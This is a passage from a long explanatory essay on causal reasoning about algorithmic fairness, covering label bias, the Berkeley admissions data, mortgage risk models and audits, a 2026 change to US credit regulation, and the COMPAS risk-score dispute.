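Whether a causal effect reproduced by a model is wrong depends largely on which outcome was recorded. The firm's records show whom the managers hired, and the managers favoured men, so the 10-point direct effect reproduces their preference. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) gives criteria, based on the causal graph, for deciding when a recorded label is a biased stand-in for the outcome people care about. For this firm, that outcome is presumably job performance. Suppose the firm had a sound measure of performance for all applicants, including those it rejected, and the qualification really did improve performance. An accurate model would still give women lower scores on average, because fewer of them have the qualification, but it is much less clear that the firm would be doing anything wrong.

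The path must also be legitimate. If the qualification is a course that the firm offered mainly to men, the indirect effect is hard to defend, however well the course predicts performance. Grabowicz and colleagues recommend removing the influence of the protected attribute from such a feature before using it in the model.

In law, this question falls under business necessity. Tschantz reports a common worry that the defence now covers almost anything that furthers a business's goals, so a predictive model would pass nearly automatically. Tschantz also describes a proposal by Westreich and Grimmelmann that would require employers to show that a model's scores explain job performance and are not merely correlated with it. The firm in the example could not show even a correlation with job performance, because it has only predicted its managers' choices.

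Plečko and Bareinboim require the attribute's effect on the score to equal its effect on the real outcome along any path that a court permits as a business necessity, and to be zero along every other path. Forbidding every path leads to statistical parity and permitting every path leads to predictive parity, so the two standards are the ends of a range. If a court permitted the path through the qualification but not the direct one, the firm's scores would need a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of 8 points. The original model fails because of its 10-point direct effect. The model without sex narrowly fails because its indirect effect is 8.4 points, and the averaged model passes.

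The court would also have to decide whether the threshold may change the effect. Under what *Mind the Gap* calls weak business necessity, a permitted path may carry the effect that exists in the outcome, but the threshold must not change it. Under strong business necessity, the threshold may increase or reduce the effect by any amount. With a threshold of 0.5, the averaged model has an indirect effect of 20 points, 8 from the past decisions and 12 from the threshold, so it satisfies only the strong version.

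These definitions judge the score and the threshold separately. At a threshold of 0.5, the original model and the averaged model hire exactly the same people, yet the original fails even under strong business necessity, because its score has a forbidden direct effect that the threshold happens to cancel. Judging the score separately makes some sense, since a different threshold would bring the effect back, but rejected applicants might reasonably ask why the difference in scores matters to them when the decisions are the same.

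Satisfying weak business necessity can also reduce accuracy. The averaged model gives only two scores, so a threshold can produce an indirect effect of 0 or 20 points, but not 8. The firm could get an effect of 8 points by holding a lottery in which each applicant's chance of a job equals their score. Its decisions would then agree with the managers' about 59% of the time, compared with 71% for the threshold of 0.5.

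## Berkeley graduate admissions in 1973

At the invented firm, fewer women than men had the qualification that managers valued. The corresponding mediator at the University of California, Berkeley, was the department an applicant chose. In 1973 Eugene Hammel, an associate dean there, noticed that the graduate programmes had admitted a much smaller share of female applicants than of male applicants. Pearl and Mackenzie write in *The Book of Why* (2018) that he wanted to know the reason before anyone else asked, and that he called in the statistician Peter Bickel. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell published the results in 1975 as *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*.

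### The missing 277 women

Berkeley received graduate applications from 8,442 men and 4,321 women for the autumn of 1973. It admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women, 277 fewer women than expected if sex and admission were unrelated. Chance could not plausibly explain a shortfall that large. Bickel and colleagues called such a pattern "bias" and reserved "discrimination" for decisions influenced by an applicant's sex when it has no bearing on their qualifications.

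Since each department's faculty largely made its own decisions, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell looked for the departments responsible for the overall shortfall of women. Of 101 departments, 85 had applicants of both sexes and had rejected at least one applicant. Four of these had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, but their combined shortfall was only 26 women. Six others had admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64 men.

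The shortfall arose because women more often applied to departments that were hard to get into. They made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English and 2% of those to mechanical engineering. Bickel and colleagues therefore recalculated the expected number of women department by department, multiplying each department's overall admission rate by the number of women who had applied there. The total was 1,433. Berkeley had admitted 1,493 women, which was 60 more than expected, rather than 277 fewer as in the original calculation.

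Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox: a difference between two groups that shrinks, disappears or reverses once the population is divided into parts. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in a textbook passage also titled *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest departments:

| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
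| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

Over half the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A or B, which admitted most of their applicants. Pearl and Mackenzie write that department after department favoured women. This is an overstatement, because C and E admitted men at slightly higher rates and 75 of the 85 departments showed no significant difference.

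### Direct and indirect effects

The usual causal graph is sex → department → admission, with another arrow directly from sex to admission. If we assume for now that there are no confounders, an analyst can find the direct effect by applying each department's male admission rate to the women who applied there. Across the six departments, this gives an overall rate of 30.3%, which is also the women's actual rate. The direct effect is therefore about zero, and the whole gap of 14 percentage points is indirect.

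That zero is an average of departmental differences that offset each other. At the men's rates, department A would have admitted about 22 fewer women than it did, C and E together about 33 more, and B, D and F together about 12 fewer. Most of these differences could be due to chance, but the one in department A is too large.

The answer also depends on whose choice of department the analyst holds fixed. Freedman and colleagues weight each department by its total number of applicants and get admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women, a gap of 4 points in women's favour. Weighting by the men's choices widens the gap to 7 points (44.5% against 51.5%), and weighting by the women's choices removes it. Most of this variation comes from department A, which drew 31% of the men but only 6% of the women. The women's choices seem the relevant weights for a complaint on behalf of the women who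 actually applied.

Bickel and colleagues knew that a campus-wide average could hide unfair departments, so they also pooled five years of decisions for each department. Two of the 94 stood out for admitting fewer women than expected, one by 16 (29%) and the other by 40 (7%). They thought the shortfall at one of the two was probably due to a drive to recruit minority students, most of whom were men.

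### What a model would learn from these decisions

A model trained on the six departments' decisions, with sex and department as inputs, would learn the twelve admission rates in the table. Its scores would be calibrated and would reproduce the 14-point gap. Removing sex from the inputs would widen the gap to about 15.5 points, because women would lose their advantage in department A.

With a single threshold of 0.5, the model would admit everyone who applied to department A or B and nobody else. It would therefore admit 51% of the men and 7% of the women. These decisions would match the committees' in 71% of cases, and changing the sex on an application would never change the result.

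No university would use that rule, since every department has places to fill. Suppose instead that each department admits its highest-scoring applicants until it has filled its usual number of places. Department C had about 322 places and 325 male applicants. Men there score 0.37 and women 0.34, so men would take every place and all 593 women would be rejected. In department A, all 108 women would get in, along with 60% of the men. A real model would also have grades and test scores, which would make the outcome much less extreme. But the 3-point difference in department C, which is small enough to be chance, would still put every woman near the cut-off at a disadvantage.

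### Is the path through the department legitimate?

Kilbertus and colleagues' 2017 paper uses the term "resolving variables" for the variables that its sceptic accepts as legitimate. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the protected attribute influences a resolving variable in a way people accept as nondiscriminatory, and any path that avoids all such variables is unresolved discrimination. By contrast, any influence that travels through a proxy, such as an applicant's first name, counts against the rule.

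If department is a resolving variable, only the direct arrow matters, and the figures above give little evidence that Berkeley discriminated against women. If it is not, Berkeley is responsible for the whole 14-point gap. *Fair Enough?* (2023) follows the first reading and treats comparisons within departments as appropriate when the mediator is legitimate. Pearl and Mackenzie accept that reading because whatever pushed women away from technical fields was outside Berkeley's control.

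*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) points out that the outcome can still be unfair if socialisation shaped the choice of department. Bickel and colleagues had made much the same point, writing that women were "shunted by their socialization and education" into crowded and poorly funded fields. Their main example was mathematics. Departments that required more of it tended to be easier to enter, partly because people without the preparation could not apply and crowded into other fields. A girl who dropped mathematics at school could therefore face more competition for a graduate place years later.

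They still thought it mattered where the unfairness arose. They warned that federal agencies looking only at the raw gap would have felt justified in withholding research money from Berkeley, which would have hurt female students too. Their suggestions included using the university's influence to equalise the preparation of girls and boys at school.

The argument from control covers only half of the path, however. Berkeley may not have shaped what women wanted to study, but a university has some say in how many places each department offers. If Berkeley had kept English small because women studied it, department would have been a proxy for sex, and the admission figures could have been exactly the same. Department can therefore be a resolving variable or a proxy, depending on facts that the table leaves out. Even with those facts, people would have to decide how much responsibility a university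 bears for what happened to its applicants before they applied.

### A hidden factor behind department and admission

The analysis so far assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both the applicant's choice of department and the admission decision. The statistician William Kruskal challenged Bickel on this assumption. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kruskal constructed an example in which a hidden factor, such as the applicant's state of residence, makes the comparison within departments give the wrong answer.

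Bickel and colleagues' illustration of Simpson's paradox can show how residence might do this. Their imaginary department of "social warfare" admits 50 of 150 men and 150 of 450 women, a third of each. Suppose the department admits every Californian man and every woman from another state, and refuses everyone else. If 50 of the men and 300 of the women are Californian, this invented policy produces the same figures. Yet sex affects every decision, and if the women had applied as men with the same residence, the department would have admitted two-thirds of them.

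A less contrived hidden factor is preparation for a particular subject, which Bhadane and colleagues also suggest. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply to a university with two departments, and half of each sex is well prepared in mathematics. Engineering gets 50 well-prepared men, 50 poorly prepared men and 50 well-prepared women, because women with weaker mathematics don't dare to apply. Everyone else applies to English, which ignores mathematics and admits 30% of each sex. Engineering admits 80% of well-prepared men and 40% of poorly prepared men, and a woman's chance of admission there is 20 percentage points lower than that of an equally prepared man.

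Engineering then admits 60% of its male applicants (the average of 80% and 40%) and 60% of its female applicants (80% minus the penalty). An auditor who compares the sexes within each department finds no difference. But if the 50 women had written "male" on their forms, 40 would have been admitted instead of 30. Sex and preparation are unrelated among all 400 applicants but strongly related among those who chose engineering. As with the unrecorded family contacts at the invented firm, the women who applied to engineering are a select group, and their better preparation hides the penalty.

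Without the penalty, engineering would admit 80% of the women and 60% of the men, close to the real department A's 82% and 62%. Department A's admission rates are consistent with it favouring women, treating everyone alike but attracting unusually strong women, or even holding strong women to a higher standard.

The assumption that male and female applicants within a discipline do not differ in qualifications would rule this out. Bickel and colleagues stated that assumption but called it clearly false in its most extensive sense, giving mathematics as the reason. They thought Graduate Record Examination scores and undergraduate grades could test it in principle, but that doing so would be enormously difficult in practice.

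Bhadane and colleagues tested whether a hidden factor of this kind could have produced the figures without any direct effect of sex. For each department, the analyst calculates the share of all male applicants who applied there and were admitted, does the same for women, and keeps the larger share. The analyst then repeats this for those who applied there and were refused, and adds the two numbers. A sum above 100% would rule out every explanation without a direct effect. In department C the sum is 32%. Bhadane and colleagues also drew a million sets of probabilities consistent with the six departments' data, and none gave a sum above 100%. They concluded that these data are not enough to decide whether the admissions were fair.

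Berkeley could hardly have failed this test. Even if department C had admitted every man and refused every woman, the sum would have been only 44%, because 12% of the men and 32% of the women applied there. The test can detect discrimination only where a large share of the applicants apply to the same department, so passing it is not evidence that the committees were fair.

A related formula, which Bhadane and colleagues take from earlier work, gives a range for the direct effect in a single department. This is the effect of changing applicants' sex from male to female if everyone applied to that department. For department A, the figures in the table give a range from a loss of 84 percentage points to a gain of 80. The range is wide because most applicants did not apply to department A, and without further assumptions we know nothing about how it would have treated them.

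### Two graphs, two verdicts

Bickel and colleagues saw admissions committees that seemed quite fair on the whole, while Bhadane and colleagues found the question undecidable. They differ mostly over whether the causal graph allows for a hidden factor. *Implementing Causal Perception*, from 2026, studies such disagreements with two simulated credit officers and a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. The officers' causal graphs are identical except that the first has an arrow from gender to credit risk. Each officer fits a model to the same 700 applicants and judges the other 300, approving those whose predicted chance of being a good risk is at least 70%.

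The first officer approves 24% of the women and 83% of the men. The second approves 44% of the women and 61% of the men. Setting every applicant's gender to female instead of male would lower the approval rate by 45 points under the first officer's model but raise it by about 10 points under the second's. The two officers reach different decisions on 65 of the 300 applicants.

Predictive accuracy does not settle which graph is better. The first officer's model ranks a random good risk above a random bad one 56.3% of the time and the second officer's does so 55.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both models are weak, and better ones might have separated the two graphs more clearly. The estimated weight on the disputed arrow is about twice its standard error, which is only modest evidence for the arrow.

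In the experiment, each officer makes decisions with the same model that is then used to assess them, so the officers are not quite two auditors reviewing one set of decisions. The Berkeley dispute is cleaner in that respect, because the committees' decisions stay the same whichever graph an auditor draws.

*Implementing Causal Perception* treats the competing graphs as worldviews and avoids the idea that one of them is the true graph. That seems right for deciding which paths are acceptable, but it is less convincing for the arrows themselves. Whether well-prepared women were more likely than other women to apply to department A is a factual question that somebody with the applicants' files could have checked.

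### Can sex or race be a cause?

One objection to the graph's first node would remain even with better files. The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that social practices and institutions make up the category of race. On this view, a person's schooling, income and treatment by others are partly what it is to be Black or white in a given society, rather than effects of race as a separate cause. Lily Hu develops the argument in *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (Phenomenal World, 2019). If they are right, changing someone's race while holding everything else fixed may have no clear meaning.

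Both write about race, but the argument also applies to sex in the Berkeley case. Suppose being steered away from mathematics was part of what it was to be a woman in 1973. The graph has an arrow from sex to department, which represents the steering as a later effect of sex. It is then unclear what it would mean for a female applicant to English to have been a man all along but otherwise the same.

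One reply is to change what the decision-maker perceives. For Berkeley, Pearl describes an experiment in which all the female candidates keep their choice of department but write "male" on the application form. This is a definite intervention that requires no theory of sex. Researchers do much the same when they put different names on identical résumés.

Hu replies that such experiments depend on the social account they seem to avoid. If race were only a surface trait, preferring Greg to Jamal would be wrong because the employer reacted irrationally to an irrelevant detail. A preference for Katies over Claires would then be just as interesting, yet researchers don't test for it. They choose Greg and Jamal because of what those names mean in a society with a history of racial hierarchy. This is a good point about why the result matters, but it doesn't show that the experiment lacks a definite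 result. A committee that admits more applicants when their forms say "male" has treated people differently because of sex on almost any account.

The reply works for the direct effect, and so for most of what the law means by disparate treatment, but not for the indirect effect. Applicants have already chosen a department by the time the committee sees the form, so changing the sex listed on it cannot show how much of the 14-point gap sex produced through that choice. The total effect has the same problem, and so does the spurious part, which depends on the total effect. The problem is worst for counterfactual fairness, which requires changing the attribute together with everything it influences.

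Some questions about the indirect path can be restated as questions about changing the mediator, here the choice of department, while leaving sex alone. If the women had applied to the six departments in the same proportions as the men, and each department had kept its admission rate for women, Berkeley would have admitted 51.5% of them instead of 30%. The departments could not really have kept those rates with so many more applicants to A and B, but the question is still clear. A programme that prepared more girls for mathematics would be a real intervention of this kind.

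Kohler-Hausmann proposes an ideal experiment that would remove the average differences in relevant variables that racial institutions have produced, whereas an ordinary audit holds those variables equal and changes only the name. To design her experiment, a researcher would first have to decide which differences those institutions produced, which is very similar to deciding whether department is a resolving variable.

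## Mortgage models that predict default better

The hiring model and the imagined Berkeley model could only learn to copy past decisions. Mortgage lenders also find out whether borrowers repay their loans, so they can train a model on default itself. That answers one complaint about the hiring model, but it doesn't show who gains and who loses when a lender adopts a more accurate model. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) studied this question in *Predictably Unequal?*, using records of US mortgages.

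### Who gains from better predictions

The data come from two linked sets of records. One, which lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), contains each applicant's race, ethnicity, sex and income. The other contains credit scores, loan terms and payments. Together they cover 9.4 million loans made from 2009 to 2013. About 0.7% of the loans defaulted, meaning that the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within three years. The data leave out refused applicants, so the selective labels problem remains.

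The figures used here come from a September 2020 presentation by Fuster and colleagues, who compared three models with the same inputs. These included income, credit score, loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan relative to the value of the house) and state, but not race. The simplest model was a logit, a standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes that adds up a weighted contribution from each variable. A "nonlinear" logit sorted income, credit score and loan-to-value ratio into brackets, each with its own weight. The third model, a random forest, averages many decision trees, in which the importance of one variable can depend on the values of others.

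The random forest predicted default slightly better than the two logit models on loans held back for testing. It ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 86.3% of the time, compared with 85.7% for the nonlinear logit and 85.2% for the simple one. It explained only 3.2% of the variation in default (R²), compared with 2.8% for the nonlinear logit.

Better predictions help some borrowers and hurt others. Fuster and colleagues prove that the best predictions from a more flexible model have the same average as the old ones but are more spread out, so if some borrowers' estimated risk falls, other borrowers' must rise. Estimated risk was less likely to fall for Black and Hispanic borrowers than for white and Asian borrowers.

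To see what this would do to loans, they simulated competing lenders who charge each borrower the interest rate at which the loan just breaks even, and refuse anyone for whom no rate does. The spread in this table is a borrower's rate minus the market average, in percentage points:

| | Approved, logit | Approved, random forest | Average spread, logit | Average spread, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
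| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 |
| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | 0.022 | 0.060 |

Under the random forest, approval rates rise in every group, and most among Black applicants. But the gap in average interest rates between Black and white non-Hispanic borrowers grows from 0.105 percentage points to 0.150. Some of this growth comes from the extra approvals, because the newly approved Black and Hispanic borrowers pay about a percentage point more than the market average. Among people who would get a loan under both models, the gap separating Black and Hispanic borrowers from white and Asian borrowers grows from 0.06 percentage points to 0.09. An auditor would conclude that the random forest helped minority applicants if they looked only at approvals, and that it hurt them if they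 looked only at interest rates.

The simulation also needed an estimate of the causal effect of interest rates on default, which the default models could not provide. A higher rate makes default more likely, but lenders also charge more to people who were already risky. The relationship between rates and default in the data was about 1.7 times as strong as the causal effect that earlier research had found, so Fuster and colleagues scaled it down.

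### Flexibility and triangulation

A more flexible model can raise a group's estimated risk in two ways, which an invented example can separate. Suppose two groups have equal numbers of borrowers. In group 1, 10% have small loans, 80% medium and 10% large. In group 0, 40% have small loans, 20% medium and 40% large. In both groups, 3.6% of people with small or large loans default, and 2.4% of people with medium loans do. A model that can only fit a straight line from small to large gives everyone a risk of 3%, because there is no upward or downward trend. A flexible model fits the true pattern, so the average estimate rises to 3.36% for group 0 and falls to 2.64% for group 1. Fuster and colleagues call this effect flexibility, meaning that the model fits the real relationship between risk and the borrower's characteristics more closely.

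Suppose instead that loan size does not affect default, but 4% of group 0 and 2% of group 1 default. Group 0 has 80% of the small and large loans, so 3.6% of the people with those loans default, compared with 2.4% of the people with medium loans. The flexible model produces exactly the same scores as before, but this time it uses loan size as a proxy for the borrower's group, which is called triangulation. Triangulation is also why deleting sex from the hiring model failed, but a flexible model can exploit additional patterns that a straight line would miss.

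The scores are the same whether loan size truly determines risk or is only a stand-in for group membership, so they cannot distinguish the two cases. Researchers can tell them apart by adding group membership to the model, which improves the predictions if loan size is a stand-in and changes nothing otherwise.

Fuster and colleagues used the same idea to split the gain in accuracy from a logit without race to a random forest with race between the two changes. When they added race to the logit first, including its interactions with other variables, race accounted for about 8% of the improvement in R² and the switch to a random forest for the other 92%. When they switched models first, race's share was 7%. The order mattered more for precision, a measure of how many predicted defaults are real. Race's share was 31% when they added it first and 6% when they added it last. They concluded that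 the improvement came mostly from the random forest's flexibility.

The random forest was also better than the nonlinear logit at predicting who was Black or Hispanic from the same inputs, with an R² of 8.1% compared with 6.2%. So it could triangulate to some extent, even if most of its gain in accuracy had other sources.

But the 92% is a share of the gain in accuracy, not of the harm to minority borrowers. Most borrowers are white, so a model could make inaccurate predictions for a small group by using a proxy for race and barely change its overall accuracy. Flexibility can also cause harm without the model inferring anyone's race. If race affects income and credit history, a model that uses those mediators more precisely can increase the indirect effect of race on interest rates.

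A flexible model also cannot make up for information missing from credit files. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) finds that a widely used credit score predicts default less precisely for groups that lenders have traditionally under-served. The main reason is that these groups have thin credit files, not that the model fits the data poorly.

### Two opposite errors in lending audits

Outside auditors often have a lender's decisions but not its model, so they usually regress the decisions on race and a list of control variables. The coefficient on race estimates the difference in refusal rates between applicants of different races who match on the controls. This estimate depends heavily on which controls the auditor chooses.

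Suppose a bank refuses 10% of applicants with small debts and 30% of those with large debts, whatever their race. Large debts are more common among Black applicants (50%) than among white ones (25%), so the bank refuses 20% of Black applicants and 15% of white applicants. An auditor who has no data on debts will attribute the 5-point gap to race, although debt explains all of it. Here the omitted variable bias is in the audit instead of the model, and the audit overstates discrimination because it leaves out a legitimate risk factor.

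At another bank, Black and white applicants have identical finances, but staff grade each applicant A or B and mark Black applicants down, giving a B to 40% of them and to 20% of white applicants. The bank then refuses 10% of applicants with an A and 60% of those with a B, so it refuses 30% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants overall. If the auditor controls for the grade, the 10-point gap disappears, even though discrimination produced all of it. Economists call this included-variable bias.

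Debt and the grade are both mediators, and the regression treats them the same way. Adding controls reduces the risk of the first error but increases the risk of the second, so no purely statistical rule can determine when to stop adding them. The auditor has to decide which mediators are legitimate, as with the choice of department at Berkeley.

The economist Adair Morse (2018) imagines a lender that cannot see applicants' wealth but can see which high school they attended, which is correlated with wealth. Under Morse's criterion, the lender may use the school only if its unequal effect on different groups comes entirely from sorting applicants by wealth, or by some similar factor that the lender cannot observe. This test is sensible, but applying it requires data on wealth, which the lender doesn't have.

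Methods that don't use a causal graph involve the same choice. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, match each applicant with a financially similar one from the other group and compare how much each input contributed to the two applicants' scores. They found that models with similar outcomes across groups could still weigh inputs differently for different groups. They exclude residential zip codes and schools from the financial features, and they do not claim that the matches show what would happen if someone's group changed. But they also match people on the recorded outcome. If that outcome is a lender's past approval, the comparison controls for a decision that may have been discriminatory, much as the auditor did with the staff's grades.

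### Direct and indirect effects in New York mortgages

In *Decomposing Discrimination* (March 2026), Rajamanickam tried to separate the direct effect of race on mortgage refusals from the effect that passes through applicants' finances. The study uses HMDA records of 89,465 applications for home-purchase loans in New York State in 2022, 82,721 from white applicants and 6,744 from Black applicants. It examines lenders' decisions, whether made by people or software, rather than the output of a particular model.

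Lenders refused 17.0% of the Black applicants and 9.5% of the white ones. Rajamanickam estimated a total effect of 7.9 percentage points from a sample of 30,000 applications. The direct effect was 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.6), and the indirect effect was 6.1 points (4.1 to 8.0). Debt relative to income accounted for 2.4 points of the indirect effect, credit scores for 1.6, income for 1.4, and loan size relative to the house's value for 0.7.

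Like the Berkeley analysis, the standard method for such a split assumes that no unmeasured factor influences both the mediators and the decision. Rajamanickam argues that credit data violate this assumption, and gives neighbourhood disinvestment as one reason. Disinvestment can leave residents with less savings and more debt, and it can also lead to low house valuations, which make lenders refuse their loan applications.

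In an invented example, 100 mortgage applicants come from a disinvested neighbourhood and 100 from elsewhere. Lenders refuse 20% of the first group and 10% of the second because of house valuations, and ignore debts. But 60 people in the first group have high debts, compared with 20 in the second. The refusal rate is therefore 17.5% among people with high debts and 13.3% among people with low debts. An analyst who doesn't know the neighbourhoods will conclude that high debts raise the risk of refusal by about 4 percentage points, although debts have no effect. If Black applicants have higher debts, the analyst will also wrongly infer an indirect effect of race through debt.

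Rajamanickam addresses this by estimating slightly different quantities, called interventional effects. For the direct effect, the analyst draws finances at random from white applicants in similar areas and compares the predicted refusal rates for each race, rather than asking what finances a particular Black applicant would have had if they had been white. Rajamanickam argues that this works even when unmeasured factors influence both finances and decisions, and that it gives a lower bound on the ordinary direct effect.

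The proof does not seem to support this. One step treats the observed refusal rate among people with a given debt level as the rate that would result if an intervention gave everyone that debt level. In the example above, those rates differ because of the neighbourhoods. The step is valid only if no unmeasured factor influences both debts and refusals, which is the assumption the new method was supposed to avoid. Drawing the debts at random doesn't help if the estimated effect of debt is wrong.

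Another problem is that the HMDA data do not include credit scores. Rajamanickam inferred them from the interest rate for approved loans and from the lender's stated reason for refused ones. If a lender turned down a Black applicant because of race and wrote "credit history" on the form, the method would record a low credit score and count the refusal as part of the indirect effect. This is an especially direct form of included-variable bias, because the control variable comes partly from the decision it is supposed to explain.

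The estimates are still useful as a description of the gap in refusals. About three-quarters of the gap is associated with differences in recorded or inferred finances, and the rest is not. But the estimates are weak evidence about how much of the gap race caused directly.

### Profit and welfare

Many economists would start from the lender's profits instead of a causal graph. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, traces this view to Gary Becker, who in 1957 defined discrimination as a taste that employers or lenders indulge at the cost of profit. Suppose a bank sometimes refuses applicants from one group while approving applicants from another group who have the same records but are less likely to repay. It could make more money by approving some of the refused applicants in place of some of the approved ones. A bank that maximises profit using accurate predictions can't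 gain from such a swap, so it is unbiased by this definition.

If the lender knows nothing about applicants except their group, the argument leads to a simple test:

E[M | D = 1, A = 1] = E[M | D = 1, A = 0]

Here M is repayment, D = 1 means approval, and A is the group, so the test is predictive parity. As in the hiring case, a lender with more information can fail the test without any bias, because a single threshold treats all scores above it alike.

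Both versions of the bank in the opening example pass, including the one that used group membership directly. Kasy points out that this conception of fairness permits such statistical discrimination, because using group membership increases profit if it helps to predict repayment.

Kasy also argues that the conflicts between common definitions of fairness, and between fairness and profit, disappear as profits approach their maximum. This can be true only for a lender that knows almost perfectly who will repay. The bank in the example made the most profitable decisions it could with the information it had, but its error rates still differed widely between the groups. Real mortgage models have an R² of about 3%, so their predictions are far from perfect.

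Kasy mainly objects that these definitions measure whether a decision serves the decision-maker. Kasy calls presenting profit as fairness a "remarkably successful, ideological sleight of hand" and would study welfare instead. Let Y¹ be a person's welfare if the lender approves them and Y⁰ their welfare if it refuses. The difference, Y¹ − Y⁰, is the decision's effect on that person. A policymaker can compare decision rules by the distribution of welfare they produce, usually giving more weight to people who are worse off.

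This is also a causal question, but it concerns the decision's effects rather than its causes. To evaluate the switch to a random forest, an analyst would need to know how much the newly approved borrowers gain from owning a home, how much the higher rates cost other borrowers, and what happens to people who default. The simulated approvals and interest rates are a start, but they measure none of these. A welfare comparison also would not establish whether a lender had wronged a particular applicant, which is what a discrimination claim is about. Kasy still sees a reason to study bias, because it is one mechanism that produces inequality and a point where policy can intervene.

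### US credit law after the 2026 rule

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits US lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, the main regulation that implements the Act. From 1977, the regulation referred to an "effects test", the credit version of disparate impact. On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), with an effective date 90 days later. The rule removes the effects test and states that the Act does not provide for it.

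Under the new text, lenders may consider any information as long as they do not use it to discriminate on a prohibited basis. According to the official commentary, the Act does not prohibit practices that are neutral on their face, except for criteria that work as proxies and that someone "designed or applied" "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics. A credit-scoring system may not use race or sex as an input, and may use age only within limits.

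The CFPB reasons that ECOA lacks the language about effects that led the Supreme Court to allow disparate-impact claims under other laws. It also worries that the risk of liability under the effects test pushes lenders to consider race when they design their policies. Most of the about 64,500 comments it received opposed the change. Some opponents argued that disparate impact matters more as lenders adopt complex AI systems.

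Under the new text, a violation depends on intention, which neither predictive nor causal tests measure. If a random forest raises minority borrowers' interest rates through flexibility, the lender does not violate ECOA as the CFPB now reads it. The same seems true of triangulation, as long as nobody intended the model to use a proxy for race. Rajamanickam matches the indirect effect to disparate impact under ECOA, but the regulation no longer recognises disparate impact.

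Mortgage lenders must also comply with the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that this law allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB's rule does not affect that decision, so the rule matters more for credit cards and other non-housing loans. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows such claims. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued over the rule on 27 May 2026 in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, they argue that the CFPB exceeded its authority.

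## The COMPAS risk score

Many US courts use risk scores to predict whether defendants will commit another crime. One such score is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe, now called equivant. People booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, usually answer a questionnaire. The software combines their answers with their criminal records to produce risk scores from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. The county uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

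### The 2016 dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the scores were biased against Black defendants. Its reporters had obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and they kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to court and jail records by name and date of birth, which produced a wrong match in about 4% of the cases they checked. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. These are the results for Black and white defendants, with medium and high scores combined as "flagged":

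| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Re-arrest rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Re-arrest rate among flagged defendants | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica objected to COMPAS's error rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS flagged Black people almost twice as often as white people. Among those with a new arrest, it gave low scores to 48% of white defendants but 28% of Black defendants.

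Northpointe replied that the scores were calibrated, so that a given score meant about the same risk for Black and white defendants. The last row of the table broadly supports this. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, re-analysed ProPublica's data and found no evidence of predictive bias by race. Humerick (2020) explains in *Reprogramming Fairness* that both sides' claims were true.

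The scores were calibrated by race but not by sex. ProPublica estimated that, among people with a high score, 61% of men and 48% of women reoffended within two years. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. As in the hiring example, a model that leaves out sex can be poorly calibrated within each sex.

ProPublica also fitted a regression that compared defendants with the same sex, age group, number of prior offences, degree of charge and later re-arrest outcome. The fitted chance of a flag is 18% for a white man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, a felony charge and no new arrest, and 26% for a Black man with the same characteristics. ProPublica's statement that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score comes from this regression. It resembles an estimate of the direct effect of race, but because it also controls for re-arrest,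 which happens after COMPAS produces the score, it is closer to a comparison of error rates that adjusts for age and criminal record.

ProPublica's data also contained an error. Its reporters left out people they could not follow for two years, but kept some who already had a new arrest. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), this raised the overall re-arrest rate from 36% to 45%. The error rates barely changed, because each covers only people with a new arrest or only people without one. But the re-arrest rate among flagged defendants depends on the mix of the two groups. With the same error rates and the corrected mix, it would fall from 61% to about 52%.

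### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Suppose police re-arrest 50 of 100 people in group 1 and 20 of 100 in group 0. A risk tool flags 60% of the people in each group who are later re-arrested, so its false negative rate is 40% in both. It also satisfies predictive parity, because 75% of the people it flags in each group are re-arrested.

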